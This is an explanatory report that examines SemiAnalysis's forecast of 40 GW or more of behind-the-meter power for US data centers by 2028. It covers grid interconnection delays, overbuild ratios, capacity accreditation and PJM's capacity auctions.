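# SemiAnalysis's forecast of 40 gigawatts of behind-the-meter power for US data centers by 2028

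## How data centers get their power

In *US Grid Constraints* (2026), Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that on-site, or behind-the-meter, power plants will supply 40 gigawatts or more of US data centers by 2028. They expect such plants to supply well over half of the new data centers that open in the country from 2028 on. They argue that the public grid cannot add dependable capacity as fast as AI companies want it.

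A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW). It measures how fast equipment produces or consumes electricity, and a large nuclear reactor produces about one. The 40 GW that SemiAnalysis forecasts is just under half the record demand on ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, which reached 85.5 GW in August 2023 (ERCOT, 2026). *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) equates 90 GW with roughly nine New York Cities, which would make 40 GW about four. The federal energy regulator, FERC (2026), has suggested defining a "large load" as a new customer of 50 MW or more, and developers now want over twenty times that for the biggest AI campuses.

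### Waiting for the grid

A data center normally buys its electricity from a utility that promises firm service. To keep that promise, the utility works out how much generation and how many power lines it needs to meet the new customer's demand in every hour, builds whatever is missing, and charges the cost either to all its customers or to the new one (Kahrl and Frick, *Speed to Power*, 2026).

The process of getting that service is called interconnection. *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* (Thomas and Matevosyan, 2026) divides it into seven phases: preliminary talks, a formal application, a first screening, a study of the load's effect on the wider system, a study of the facilities it needs, a signed agreement, and finally construction and testing. Many utilities improvise instead of following a set sequence.

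Construction usually takes longer than the paperwork. Kahrl and Frick cite one transmission owner, American Transmission Company, which allows 6 to 18 months for its studies but 18 to 60 months for any job that needs a line extension. Thomas and Matevosyan estimate that major new transmission can take about ten years, including around seven for planning and permits. A data center takes two or three years to build. New power plants wait in a separate queue, and *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) puts the time from request to operation at five years for most types.

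By mid-2026 large customers had asked ERCOT to connect more than 438 GW, about five times its record demand, and nearly 90% of that was for data centers. Much of this will never be built. Developers who don't know which utility can connect them soonest apply to several, and Pandey and colleagues report that in mid-2024 the utility AEP Ohio held 35 GW of requests, 68% of them from applicants who did not control the land. Every request still takes up engineers' time. Energy Central, relaying the *San Antonio Express-News*, reports that the Texas process was designed for 8 to 15 large requests a quarter but was receiving up to 100, and that new requests forced engineers to study earlier ones again. ERCOT now studies requests in batches.

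Utilities can miss the dates they promise for delivering power. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give the example of a utility that offers 500 MW for 2027 and later changes the date to 2029 because it cannot get transformers and high-voltage breakers sooner. The utility often pays no penalty. Estimates of the longest waits range from seven years, in Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid*, to a decade, in Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026), but they are little guide to the wait at a typical site. Even Cohen, Sylla and Choudhary, who argue against on-site gas plants in *The Case for Grid-Connected Data Centers* (2026), accept that years of waiting give developers a powerful reason to build them.

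### Which side of the meter

An electricity meter sits where a site's wires join the grid's. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) use the meter as a boundary, with public substations, pylons and power plants in front of it and the site's own switchgear, batteries and generators behind it. Behind-the-meter (BTM) power is therefore electricity generated on the customer's side. Kahrl and Frick also include data centers that connect behind a power plant's meter. JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load* describes this arrangement in PJM, the grid for 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states plus Washington, DC. The data center connects on the generator's side of the plant's grid connection and does not need a direct grid connection of its own.

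A data center with a generator behind the meter may or may not also draw power from the grid. The industry's terms add to the confusion because people use "behind-the-meter", "off-grid", "islanded" and "co-located" almost interchangeably. For instance, Newsroom America's headline refers to off-grid plants, but the article counts behind-the-meter ones and notes that some may supply power only until a grid connection arrives.

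Holbrook and colleagues sort sites by their connection instead:

- Grid-supplied: the public network supplies the data center, which keeps generators only for emergencies.
- Grid-parallel: the site's own plant and the grid can both supply the data center.
- Export-only: the local plant supplies the data center and may send surplus power out, but the site may not draw power in to run its computers.
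- Off-grid: the local plant supplies everything, with no working grid connection.

The term "grid-parallel" covers a wide range of arrangements. Holbrook and colleagues illustrate this range with a data center that needs 1,000 MW, varying the size of its own power plant and its withdrawal limit, which is the most power it may take from the grid.

| Version | On-site plant | Withdrawal limit | At full load | If the whole plant fails |
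|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-led | 250 MW | 1,000 MW | Grid supplies 750 MW | Grid can carry the full load |
| Plant-led, full-sized connection | 1,200 MW | 1,000 MW | Plant can supply everything | Grid can carry the full load |
| Plant-led, limited connection | 1,200 MW | 250 MW | Plant must supply at least 750 MW | Site must replace or shed at least 750 MW |

All three sites have generators behind the meter, but they place very different demands on the grid. The plant-led site with a full-sized connection might import almost nothing all year, but if its service is firm, the utility must still keep 1,000 MW ready in case the plant stops. Limiting withdrawals to 250 MW cuts that obligation by three quarters, and new Texas connection rules allow this kind of arrangement. A forecast that most new data centers will be BTM therefore doesn't imply that most will leave the grid. SemiAnalysis expects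 many hybrids, and its *Energy Model* describes new sites as "energy parks" that combine a grid connection with their own generation.

A data center whose circuit runs into a grid-connected power plant is itself connected to the grid, even while the plant is exporting power. Export-only sites like this are easy to mistake for off-grid ones, but they share the grid's frequency and benefit from its inertia, the spinning mass of many generators that slows any sudden change. An off-grid site has to provide that stability itself.

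### Bridge, backup or island

Developers often plan on-site generation as bridge power, which runs a data center until the utility connects it to the grid and then serves as backup. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did this at its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis. According to Pandey and colleagues, bridge power saves money as well as time, because turbines that start quickly can later serve as backup in place of the diesel generators a data center would otherwise buy.

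Other developers intend to keep their own plant as the main source and add the grid as backup to make their supply more reliable. Engineers measure reliability in nines. Two nines means power is available 99% of the time, which allows about 88 hours without it a year, and three nines, or 99.9%, allows just under nine hours. Pandey and colleagues put the average for the US grid at 99.93%, or about six hours without power a year. Holbrook and colleagues have seen projects that plan for two or three nines while running without the grid and expect one more nine after connecting to it.

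Some sites are meant to stay permanently islanded, with no live grid connection. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that Meta designed its Ohio campus never to connect to the PJM grid. They write that most behind-the-meter sites are instead bridges, which use on-site power until they can connect to the grid. S&P Global likewise reports that most analysts expect on-site power to be temporary. But plants built as bridges can stay in use longer than intended. Musfika Mishi of the consultancy BloombergNEF, quoted by Newsroom America, warned of "fossil fuel lock-in" once the plants exist.

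A data center can open as a behind-the-meter site in 2028 and be supplied by the grid by 2033. Adding up each year's new behind-the-meter sites would therefore overstate how much computing still depended on data centers' own power plants at the end of the period.

### Gigawatts of engines and gigawatts of computing

A more basic difficulty is that "gigawatts" can measure either IT capacity or nameplate capacity. IT capacity is the electrical load of the computing equipment alone. Nameplate capacity is the maximum output for which a manufacturer rates a generator. An on-site plant needs considerably more nameplate capacity than the data center's IT capacity, and the ratio of nameplate to IT capacity is called the overbuild ratio.

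The best worked example is a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, where the power company VoltaGrid is supplying 2.3 GW of gas engines for 1.4 GW of IT capacity:

2.3 GW ÷ 1.4 GW ≈ 1.64

Pandey and colleagues break this into two parts. Cooling and other overheads raise the site's peak demand to between 1.4 and 1.5 times its IT capacity, or roughly 2.0 to 2.1 GW. Spare engines then add another 10 to 17%. The parts multiply, and the low end of one range goes with the high end of the other:

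1.4 GW × 1.4 × 1.17 ≈ 2.3 GW

1.4 GW × 1.5 × 1.10 ≈ 2.3 GW

Most of the gap would exist even if the site were connected to the grid. A grid-connected site in Texas needs the same allowance for cooling, and its utility connection has to be big enough for the hottest day. Leaving the grid adds only the spare engines. At 4.25 MW per engine, the size Holbrook and colleagues give, the plant has about 540 engines, of which roughly 50 to 80 would be spares.

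The ratio is not a constant, and I would not lean on 1.64 for any other site without knowing its design.

Pandey and colleagues describe supplying a site that needs 200 MW in total, including overheads, with either 26 engines of 11 MW each or nine turbines of 30 MW each. The engines total 286 MW, 43% more than the site needs, and the turbines total 270 MW, 35% more. Shackelford has a smaller margin, probably because losing one of several hundred small engines makes little difference. Turbines produce less in hot weather, so a site in the Southwest would need ten or eleven instead of nine. Batteries, a backup grid connection or a tenant who tolerates more downtime can all reduce the number of spares.

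It matters greatly whether the forecast's 40 GW refers to IT capacity or generators. At Shackelford's ratio, 40 GW of IT capacity would need about 66 GW of generators, while 40 GW of generators would support only about 24 GW of IT capacity. Published figures often don't clearly distinguish the two. Thomas, whose firm Cleanview tracks energy projects, wrote that developers had announced about 90 GW of behind-the-meter *generation* by June 2026. A month later, Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reported that 59 *data centers* with a combined capacity of about 90 GW planned to build their own power. If these figures describe the same projects, at least one is probably wrong.

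### From Memphis to common practice

On-site power at this scale is recent. In 2024 xAI built a cluster of 100,000 AI chips in Memphis in four months by bypassing the grid with truck-mounted turbines and engines, many of them rented. Few others were doing the same. But in Ohio, the main utility around Columbus had stopped taking data center applications in March 2023, and The New York Times' *Why tech giants are ditching the power grid* describes how developers in nearby New Albany responded by starting to go off-grid.

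Plans for behind-the-meter (BTM) power spread quickly in 2025. OpenAI and Oracle ordered the Shackelford engines that October, in what Pandey and colleagues called the largest order yet for on-site gas generation. Cleanview's first survey, in early 2026, found 46 data centers planning their own power, and *AI Data Centers Go Off the Grid* reports that developers had announced 90% of those projects in 2025. Briefly's *Why tech giants are ditching the power grid*, a summary of the *Times* article, reports that on-site data center plants made up 39% of the US gas capacity in development at the end of 2025, up from 5% in 2024. By February 2026, developers of about a third of new data center projects intended to rely on BTM power, according to Uptime Institute's *Regulations for behind-the-meter power are emerging* (2026).

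In 2026 the more cautious companies also turned to behind-the-meter power. Holbrook and colleagues count over 5 GW of nameplate capacity in Microsoft's behind-the-meter deals that year, and note that Google, long the most reluctant of the large cloud companies to use on-site gas, is installing 930 MW of off-grid turbines at one campus.

Announced capacity still far exceeds operating capacity. Newsroom America reports Cleanview's figures for autumn 2026 as more than 115 GW announced, 15.8 GW under construction and 4.9 GW operating. Holbrook and colleagues expected about 3 GW of US IT capacity to be running on behind-the-meter power by the end of the year. The two estimates are consistent, because 3 GW of computing would need 4.9 GW of generators at Shackelford's ratio. The match is this close partly by luck, since the two firms count different projects at different dates.

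## What SemiAnalysis forecast and how it reached the number

SemiAnalysis published the 40 GW figure on June 25, 2026, in an article titled *US Grid Constraints: Towards 40GW+ of Behind-The-Meter Datacenter by 2028?* People who repeat the forecast tend to drop the question mark. In the free part of the article, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues mention 40 GW only in the title and don't show how they reached it. Reaching 40 GW by the end of 2028 would take a thirteenfold increase from the about 3 GW of US computing on behind-the-meter power at the end of 2026.

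They make three firmer claims in the text:

- US data center additions will rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW by 2030.
- Behind-the-meter power will supply "well over half" of new US data centers in 2028 and after.
- The market for behind-the-meter equipment for data centers will pass 50 GW a year by 2029.

According to the subtitle, the second claim applies to each year's new data centers, so "half" is an annual share. It could be a share of sites or of gigawatts, and the difference matters for hybrids. A 1,000 MW campus that may draw 250 MW from the grid could count as one behind-the-meter site or as 750 MW of behind-the-meter supply.

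The third claim is about the "total addressable market", the most that all suppliers together could sell. The 50 GW figure counts equipment, so it is presumably nameplate capacity. At Shackelford's overbuild ratio of 1.64, 50 GW of equipment would serve about 30 GW of IT capacity.

### Demand, headroom and new supply

SemiAnalysis estimates how much power data centers will need, then subtracts the spare capacity on the existing grid and the capacity that new power plants will add. It expects behind-the-meter power to fill most of the difference.

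SemiAnalysis starts its demand estimate with individual data centers. Its *Datacenter Industry Model* covers more than 5,000 facilities, and its analysts estimate their size and completion dates from property records, permits and satellite images. They compare the result with a forecast of AI chip demand and with the revenue that AI companies can earn from the computing.

This approach's estimates have changed little over short periods. A week before the forecast, *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) reported that in six months the estimates for the end of 2026 had changed by about 1% for data centers that North American hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for leased data centers. But 2028 is harder to forecast than 2026, because most of the 2026 buildings were already under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues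 write that their model places speculative projects announced for 2026 in 2028 or later, but also that they keep low-probability projects out of their timelines, so it is unclear how much speculative capacity the 2028 figure contains.

Headroom, the second block, is accredited capacity minus peak demand and required reserves. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues cite the example of PJM, whose capacity auction for 2027/28 fell about 6.5 GW short of its reserve target. They calculate that headroom across the country is already close to zero and turns negative by 2027. In September, Holbrook and colleagues wrote that the grid would run out of headroom in 2028. This one-year difference matters much more for a 2028 forecast than for a 2030 one.

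For the third block, SemiAnalysis tracks about 40,000 generating assets and forecasts when each new one will start running. It expects solar farms and batteries to each add over 20 GW of nameplate capacity a year, and gas plants to add less than 10 GW a year in 2026 and 2027. Grid operators count only part of that capacity as dependable supply, so the net gain in accredited capacity is about 15 GW a year, rising toward 20 GW or more by the end of the decade. Few large gas plants can be built sooner because turbines and the transformers that connect them now take three to four years to deliver, up from about 18 months.

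Put together, the calculation is:

demand from new data centers − spare headroom − data centers' share of new accredited capacity = demand the grid cannot serve

The last term is only a shortfall. Calling it behind-the-meter power requires the further argument that on-site plants come online faster and on more certain schedules than the alternatives. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues exclude load flexibility from their article, although they accept that it could easily free up tens of gigawatts if data centers agreed to cut their grid use for a limited number of hours a year. They doubt that commercial terms and regulation will change fast enough.

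Some of the shortfall might also never need filling. The demand block is a forecast of the data centers that developers will finish, and some of those developers already plan to generate their own power. If their power plants fall through, the data centers may too, which would remove that demand. SemiAnalysis also separately logs each disclosed order for on-site equipment, which gives it a second source of evidence. Holbrook and colleagues put firm orders at 75 GW of nameplate capacity by September 2026, without specifying whether that figure is for the US or worldwide.

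### One year's additions or a running total

The title could mean that developers will add 40 GW of behind-the-meter data centers in 2028 alone, or that the total will reach 40 GW by then. The text does not include the 2028 demand figure needed to test the two readings.

The 21 GW and 84 GW are almost certainly yearly additions. The journalist 李 read them that way in *SemiAnalysis：美国电网容量2027年或转负，AI数据中心被迫走向"自备电源"时代*, and later SemiAnalysis figures fit only that reading. In November, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) put US additions at 33.8 GW in 2027 for the top 20 states alone and 62.2 GW in 2028 for the whole country. Those two years add up to 96 GW, which is already more than 84 GW.

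What follows is an illustration and not SemiAnalysis's own calculation. If additions grow at a constant rate, they rise by about 41% a year:

21 GW × 1.414 × 1.414 ≈ 42 GW in 2028

If they grow along a straight line, they rise by 15.75 GW a year:

21 GW + 15.75 GW + 15.75 GW = 52.5 GW in 2028

New power plants add about 15 GW of accredited capacity a year, but factories, homes and other users will take some of it. The table varies how much is left for data centers. The running total is the 3 GW expected at the end of 2026 plus the shortfalls for 2027 and 2028. This assumes that no headroom remains and that on-site power fills the whole shortfall.

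| New grid capacity left for data centers | Added in 2028, constant growth | Added in 2028, straight line | Total by end of 2028, constant growth | Total by end of 2028, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 GW a year | 27 GW | 38 GW | 45 GW | 62 GW |
| 10 GW a year | 32 GW | 43 GW | 55 GW | 72 GW |
| 5 GW a year | 37 GW | 48 GW | 65 GW | 82 GW |

The 40 GW could be either one year's additions or a running total. For it to be one year's additions, demand would have to grow faster than the constant-growth path, unless other users took nearly all the new grid capacity. As a running total, 40 GW is slightly below the lowest case in the table, which is consistent with the title's "40GW+".

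Equipment orders also suggest that the 40 GW is a running total through 2028, not the amount added that year. At Shackelford's ratio, a total of 40 GW of IT capacity would need about 66 GW of generators, which is within the 75 GW of orders that Holbrook and colleagues counted. Adding 40 GW in 2028 alone, on top of the 3 GW from 2026 and at least 15 GW in 2027, would need about 95 GW. Buyers could still order more in time, so this is only a hint, but the running total seems more likely.

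The claim of "well over half" holds whichever reading is right. Even if data centers got all 15 GW of new grid capacity in 2028, the shortfall would be 64% of that year's additions assuming constant growth and 71% assuming a straight line.

The same subtraction implies that the grid must supply at least 18 GW in 2026, if developers add 21 GW and no more than 3 GW of it runs on on-site power. That is more than all the accredited capacity that new plants add in a year. Spare grid capacity could cover the difference, since SemiAnalysis thinks it is only now running out. But BloombergNEF (BNEF) estimates that the US grid has never connected more than about 10 GW of new data center demand in one year.

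One possible explanation is that the firms count different things. A data center can count as 100 MW of new capacity once it is complete, well before its computers draw 100 MW. If that delay is common, a gigawatt of added capacity needs less than a gigawatt of new supply in its first year, and simple subtraction overstates how much on-site power developers need by 2028.

### How errors carry through

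An error of 1 GW in demand changes the shortfall by the same 1 GW, but the shortfall is a smaller number, so the percentage error grows. Take the constant-growth case, with 42 GW of demand and all 15 GW of new grid capacity going to data centers:

| Change | Shortfall in 2028 | Share of additions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 GW | 64% |
| Demand 10% lower | 23 GW | 60% |
| Demand one-third lower | 13 GW | 46% |
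| New grid capacity of 20 GW | 22 GW | 52% |
| Another 10 GW connected through load flexibility | 17 GW | 40% |

A 10% cut in demand lowers the shortfall by 16%, and a one-third cut halves it. With 15 GW of grid supply, on-site power would fall below half of new capacity if yearly demand dropped under 30 GW. The "well over half" forecast is therefore fairly safe against small errors in demand, but not against a large drop in demand or a large increase in grid supply.

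The shortfall could also be larger if the 21 GW and 84 GW refer to IT capacity, because cooling and other overheads would require additional power. At Shackelford's peak overhead of 1.4, 15 GW of grid supply would support fewer than 11 GW of computing, and the shortfall would rise from 27 GW to about 31 GW of IT capacity. SemiAnalysis's model adjusts demand for overheads and reserves, but it is unclear from the June text whether the headline figures include that adjustment.

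Subtracting national supply from national demand also counts one region's spare capacity against another's shortage. If one region has 5 GW to spare and no new data centers while another is 5 GW short, the national shortfall is zero, but developers in the second region still need 5 GW. SemiAnalysis avoids this mistake by comparing demand and supply in each market. However, developers can build where there is spare capacity, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues acknowledge that the best developers find "hidden" headroom that even utilities have trouble seeing.

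### Changes to demand since June

In October, Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) forecast in *Datacenters 2027* that developers would add 50 GW in 2027. Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter had just called SemiAnalysis's earlier figure of 43 GW too aggressive and guessed about 25 GW. Ontiveros and colleagues responded with satellite evidence that 40 campuses due in 2027, totaling more than 24 GW, were already in an advanced stage of construction. They also counted just under $1 trillion of binding data center leases signed so far in 2026.

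The 50 GW figure is worldwide. Ontiveros and colleagues compare it with all the data center capacity that existed in the world up to 2024, and Barkin and colleagues also call it global. It is not comparable to the US-only figures of 21 GW and 84 GW. The nearest US figure is the 33.8 GW due in 2027 in SemiAnalysis's top 20 states, which falls between the roughly 30 GW and 37 GW that the two paths above give for that year. SemiAnalysis raised its world forecast by about a sixth, but there is no clear sign that it changed its US forecast for 2027.

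The US figure for 2028, 62.2 GW, exceeds both the 42 GW and the 52.5 GW in the illustration. SemiAnalysis may have raised its forecast after June or expected a jump in 2028 all along. Subtracting 15 GW of grid supply leaves 47 GW, or 76% of the year's additions.

Barkin and colleagues place 43.5 GW of that capacity in 13 states, and 金融界's *SemiAnalysis深度：11月选举如何影响算力增量？* (2026), a Chinese summary of their work, reports that developers had not started building about 93% of it. According to the same summary, a gigawatt-scale campus usually takes about two years to build. Projects on that schedule would have to start construction by the end of 2026 to open by the end of 2028. Texas, which had frozen environmental permits for data centers and their on-site plants, accounts for 18 GW.

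On November 13 SemiAnalysis cut the chip forecast that supports its demand block. According to 456X Semi-AI (2026), in *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook*, it lowered expected spending on AI chips in 2028 by 28% and reduced its forecast of their power demand by about a third. It gave three reasons:

- Revenue growth at the leading AI companies slowed in the third quarter of 2026.
- Lenders and investors became more cautious about AI infrastructure.
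- The midterm elections delayed 5.8 GW of US data centers due between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

SemiAnalysis gave the first two more weight. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) adds that financing has tightened most for projects without a hyperscaler's backing. This matters for behind-the-meter power because a developer who also builds a power plant has to raise more money before the first computer runs.

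The cut covers chips worldwide, and much of the reduction for 2030 is because SemiAnalysis now expects future chips to need less power than it had thought. The cut therefore can't be applied directly to US data centers. As a rough guide, taking a third off 62.2 GW leaves about 41 GW, close to the constant-growth figure for 2028. After 15 GW of grid supply, the shortfall would be about 26 GW, still well over half of additions. The forecast could still hold after the November cut, but mainly because the US figure for 2028 had been so much higher than the June numbers suggested.

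SemiAnalysis also warned in October that chip supply could become the tighter constraint and leave data centers in surplus in 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *SemiAnalysis：现在GPU过剩，2028年数据中心就过剩了*. Developers with empty buildings would have little reason to pay extra for power that arrives early.

### Who can see the data, and who buys it

Readers cannot reproduce SemiAnalysis's calculation from the free text, which lacks yearly demand figures between 2026 and 2030, a full set of regional headroom figures, and an estimate of how much new supply other users will take. The supporting data are in charts and in the Energy Model, a workbook SemiAnalysis sells separately from its newsletter. The June article's discussion of which suppliers will win and lose is available only to paying subscribers.

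SemiAnalysis markets the model to utilities, power producers, hyperscalers, developers, equipment makers and investors. It offers to help equipment makers find customers and investors choose energy stocks. SemiAnalysis discloses that it has also produced a report on electricity prices with Archer Daniels Midland Investor Services, a futures brokerage. Many of these clients have a stake in how large the behind-the-meter market becomes, and a dramatic forecast is good advertising for the model.

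Clients who invest on the basis of a forecast also lose money when it is wrong, which gives SemiAnalysis a reason to be accurate. Its November cut is evidence that it will publish bad news about a market its clients have invested in. Its own account of its record is weaker evidence. For instance, Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote in June that they had successfully predicted that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026, but the 1.7 GW was still CoreWeave's own guidance at the time.

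## Models of how much new load the US grid can serve

SemiAnalysis expects the grid to gain 15 GW of accredited capacity each year, well under half the nameplate capacity that developers will build. Much of the gap comes from how planners rate each plant, so the forecast depends on those ratings as well as on construction.

### From nameplate to accredited capacity

Planners worry most about the hours when a grid is likeliest to run short, such as a hot evening or a freezing dawn. They rate a plant by how much it helps in those hours, and the usual measure is effective load carrying capability (ELCC). To find the ELCC of a new solar farm, an analyst takes three steps:

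1. Simulate the grid through many years of possible weather, demand and breakdowns, and count the shortages.
2. Add the solar farm, which makes shortages rarer.
3. Raise demand until shortages are as common as they were at the start.

A farm's ELCC is the extra demand it lets the grid carry at the same risk. If a 100 MW farm lets the grid carry 30 MW more, its ELCC is 30 MW, or 30%. Gas plants also have ELCCs below 100%, because they break down and a cold snap can disable many at once.

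Each additional solar farm is worth less than the one before. For example, on a hypothetical grid one hot evening, every 100 MW of solar produces 50 MW at 5 pm, 30 MW at 6 pm, 10 MW at 7 pm and nothing at 8 pm. The table shows the remaining demand that other plants must meet.

| Hour | No solar | 100 MW of solar | 200 MW of solar | 300 MW of solar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pm | 1,200 MW | 1,150 MW | 1,100 MW | 1,050 MW |
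| 6 pm | 1,180 MW | 1,150 MW | 1,120 MW | 1,090 MW |
| 7 pm | 1,150 MW | 1,140 MW | 1,130 MW | 1,120 MW |
| 8 pm | 1,100 MW | 1,100 MW | 1,100 MW | 1,100 MW |
| Highest hour | 1,200 MW | 1,150 MW | 1,130 MW | 1,120 MW |

The first 100 MW of solar reduces the need for other plants by 50 MW, the second by 20 MW and the third by 10 MW. By then, the hour when supply is tightest has moved from 5 pm to 7 pm. Once it reaches 8 pm, more solar no longer reduces the need for other plants.

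Each added battery is worth less because batteries run out. Suppose another grid is 100 MW short from 5 pm to 9 pm. A 100 MW battery that runs for four hours stores 400 megawatt-hours (MWh), which fills the gap, so it earns full credit. Then demand grows by 100 MW, and the two hours before the gap and the two hours after it, which had just enough supply, fall short too. With the first battery in use, the remaining shortage is 100 MW for eight hours, or 800 MWh. A second four-hour battery can supply only 50 MW for that long, so it earns half credit. An eight-hour battery would earn full credit, until there were so many that only longer shortages remained. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues argue that on most US grids an extra four-hour battery already adds little.

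Grid operators do this accounting differently. PJM uses marginal ELCC, which credits every plant of a type with the value that one more plant of that type would add. In the solar example, it would rate all 300 MW at 10%, for a total of 30 MW, although the solar plants together replace 80 MW of other plants. MISO, the operator for much of the Midwest, rates plants separately for each season. ERCOT has no capacity market and no central ELCC ratings, and its planners give additional solar essentially no credit in some congested parts of Texas.

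SemiAnalysis adapts its own ELCC model to each region. A ten-percentage-point change in the average ELCC credit for the 40 GW of solar and batteries added each year would raise or lower its 15 GW figure by 4 GW.

### PJM's two short auctions

The formula for headroom is:

headroom = accredited supply − peak demand − required reserves

PJM has the most detailed public figures. It holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in a future year, and it aims to buy enough to limit shortages to one day in ten years. For 2027/28 it calculated that this would take 20% more installed capacity than the forecast peak of 164.6 GW. The average plant counted for about 77% of its installed capacity, which gives the accredited requirement:

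164.6 GW × 1.20 × 0.7717 ≈ 152.4 GW

According to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026), the auction cleared 134,478 MW, and utilities that arrange their own supply committed another 11,299 MW. The total, 145.8 GW, was 6.6 GW below the requirement. The shortfall is usually given as 6.5 GW, which subtracts about 0.1 GW for customers who had agreed to use less when prices are high.

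The requirement is lower than the peak itself because PJM credits plants by marginal ELCC. Like the solar farms in the example, PJM's plants contribute more together than the sum of their individual credits, so PJM lowers its target to match. Subtracting the peak and a 20% reserve directly from 145.8 GW would wrongly show a shortage of about 52 GW, because the headroom formula works only when all its terms use the same accounting.

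PJM published its next auction results less than three weeks after SemiAnalysis's article. The figures below come from the shortfall report and PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

| | 2027/28 | 2028/29 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast peak | 164.6 GW | 166.0 GW |
| Cleared in the auction (accredited) | 134.5 GW | 138.3 GW |
| Utilities' own supply (accredited) | 11.3 GW | 10.9 GW |
| Required (accredited) | 152.4 GW | 156.0 GW |
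| Shortfall | 6.5 GW | 6.8 GW |
| Reserve margin, against a 20% target | 14.4% | 14.4% |

The second auction confirms that PJM is short of capacity, but not that the shortage is growing quickly. Accounting changes also make the results hard to compare with the previous year's. Bidders offered only 0.5 GW more installed capacity, but the accredited value of all capacity offered rose by 3.4 GW, mainly because PJM raised its ratings. The higher ratings also account for about 2.3 GW of the 3.6 GW increase in the requirement, and higher demand accounts for the other 1.3 GW. The consultancy Aurora Energy Research (2026) estimated that rating changes alone would add nearly 6 GW of supply.

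Little of the increase came from new construction. New plants and upgrades supplied 0.5 GW of accredited capacity, while coal offers fell by 3.5 GW, mostly because of planned retirements. A higher price would not have added much capacity either. When PJM reran the auction without its price cap, the price rose from $325 to about $555 per megawatt-day, but the auction secured only 77 MW more. Bidders might have behaved differently if they had known there was no cap, but few could have built anything new in the less than two years between the auction and the start of the delivery year.

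PJM plans to hold its next auction, for 2029/30, in December 2026. PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) gives a forecast peak of 171.9 GW, up 3.6%, and in August PJM (2026) proposed a reserve target of 20.4%. Together these imply that PJM will need about 207 GW of installed capacity. That is 8 GW more than for 2028/29, for which PJM was already 8.7 GW short on the same measure.

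However, the demand forecast may be too high. PJM intends to fill the 6.8 GW gap with a "backstop" purchase of new capacity, which it now plans to open in March 2027 (PJM, 2026). It will set the final amount in April, using updated information. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think PJM could need as little as 0.63 GW, because utilities have lowered their forecasts of large loads. Revised forecasts could therefore remove around nine-tenths of a shortfall that SemiAnalysis's argument treats as physical.

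Whether the lower forecasts weaken SemiAnalysis's forecast depends on why they fell. If developers have canceled data centers, the grid has more spare capacity than it seemed to have in June. If developers are waiting longer for connections or building their own plants, grid constraints caused the drop. When PJM lowered an earlier forecast in January, Jefferies attributed the change to delays rather than weak demand, according to Utility Dive. The later cuts have no equally clear explanation.

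SemiAnalysis has also criticized the model behind PJM's reserve targets. *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) rebuilt the model, estimated that its errors cost PJM's 66 million residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027, and called it "structurally anti-growth". If the model credits existing plants with too little capacity or sets the reserve target too high, part of the shortage that SemiAnalysis cited in June is an artifact of the model.

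### Why little new gas will arrive before 2028

The best-supported part of SemiAnalysis's supply forecast is that developers will add less than 10 GW of gas a year in 2026 and 2027. Satellite images of construction sites show too few plants far enough along to open by then. The forecast is also consistent with equipment lead times. Turbines and transformers take three to four years to arrive, so a developer who wanted a plant running in early 2028 had to order them by early 2025 at the latest.

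The type of plant utilities order adds to the delay. They mostly order combustion turbines and combined-cycle plants, which generate extra electricity from a turbine's exhaust heat. Combined-cycle plants burn gas most efficiently but take four to six years to plan and build in some regions. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say that data center operators are buying up equipment that can be running sooner, such as reciprocating engines and fuel cells, for their own sites.

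Projects also fail after approval. About 57 GW of projects in PJM have finished their grid studies and signed or received connection agreements, but since 2020 developers have terminated agreements for about 24 GW, including 13.5 GW of gas. In PJM's records, permitting accounted for 29% of changes to projects' construction dates between 2023 and early 2026, and supply chains accounted for 23%.

SemiAnalysis takes these figures from PJM, so it does not independently confirm them. PJM has a reason to emphasize permits and suppliers, because critics blame the shortage on PJM's own slow studies. PJM says that it has fixed the study process and that projects are now held up at later stages. But by its own account, a plant due to open by June 2027 probably had to apply between 2015 and 2021, under the old system. PJM's delays therefore contributed to the 2027/28 shortage, even if they no longer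 hold up new applicants.

Plant retirements made the problem worse by using up the surplus just before data center demand began rising quickly. Owners closed about 54 GW of plants in PJM between 2011 and 2023, mostly while demand was flat and new gas plants were replacing old coal ones. More coal plants are due to close, although a headline in Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability* indicates that the US Energy Department has been using emergency powers to keep some open.

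The pipeline for later years is much larger. Rives and Dlin (2026), using S&P Global's data, count 156.9 GW of US fossil-fuel plants in planning or early construction, about 98% of it gas. At 10 GW a year, developers would need more than 15 years to finish them all. Many will never be finished. Rives and Dlin cite Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's finding that in 2025 developers withdrew more than 750 GW of plants of all kinds from connection queues and added 600 GW of new requests.

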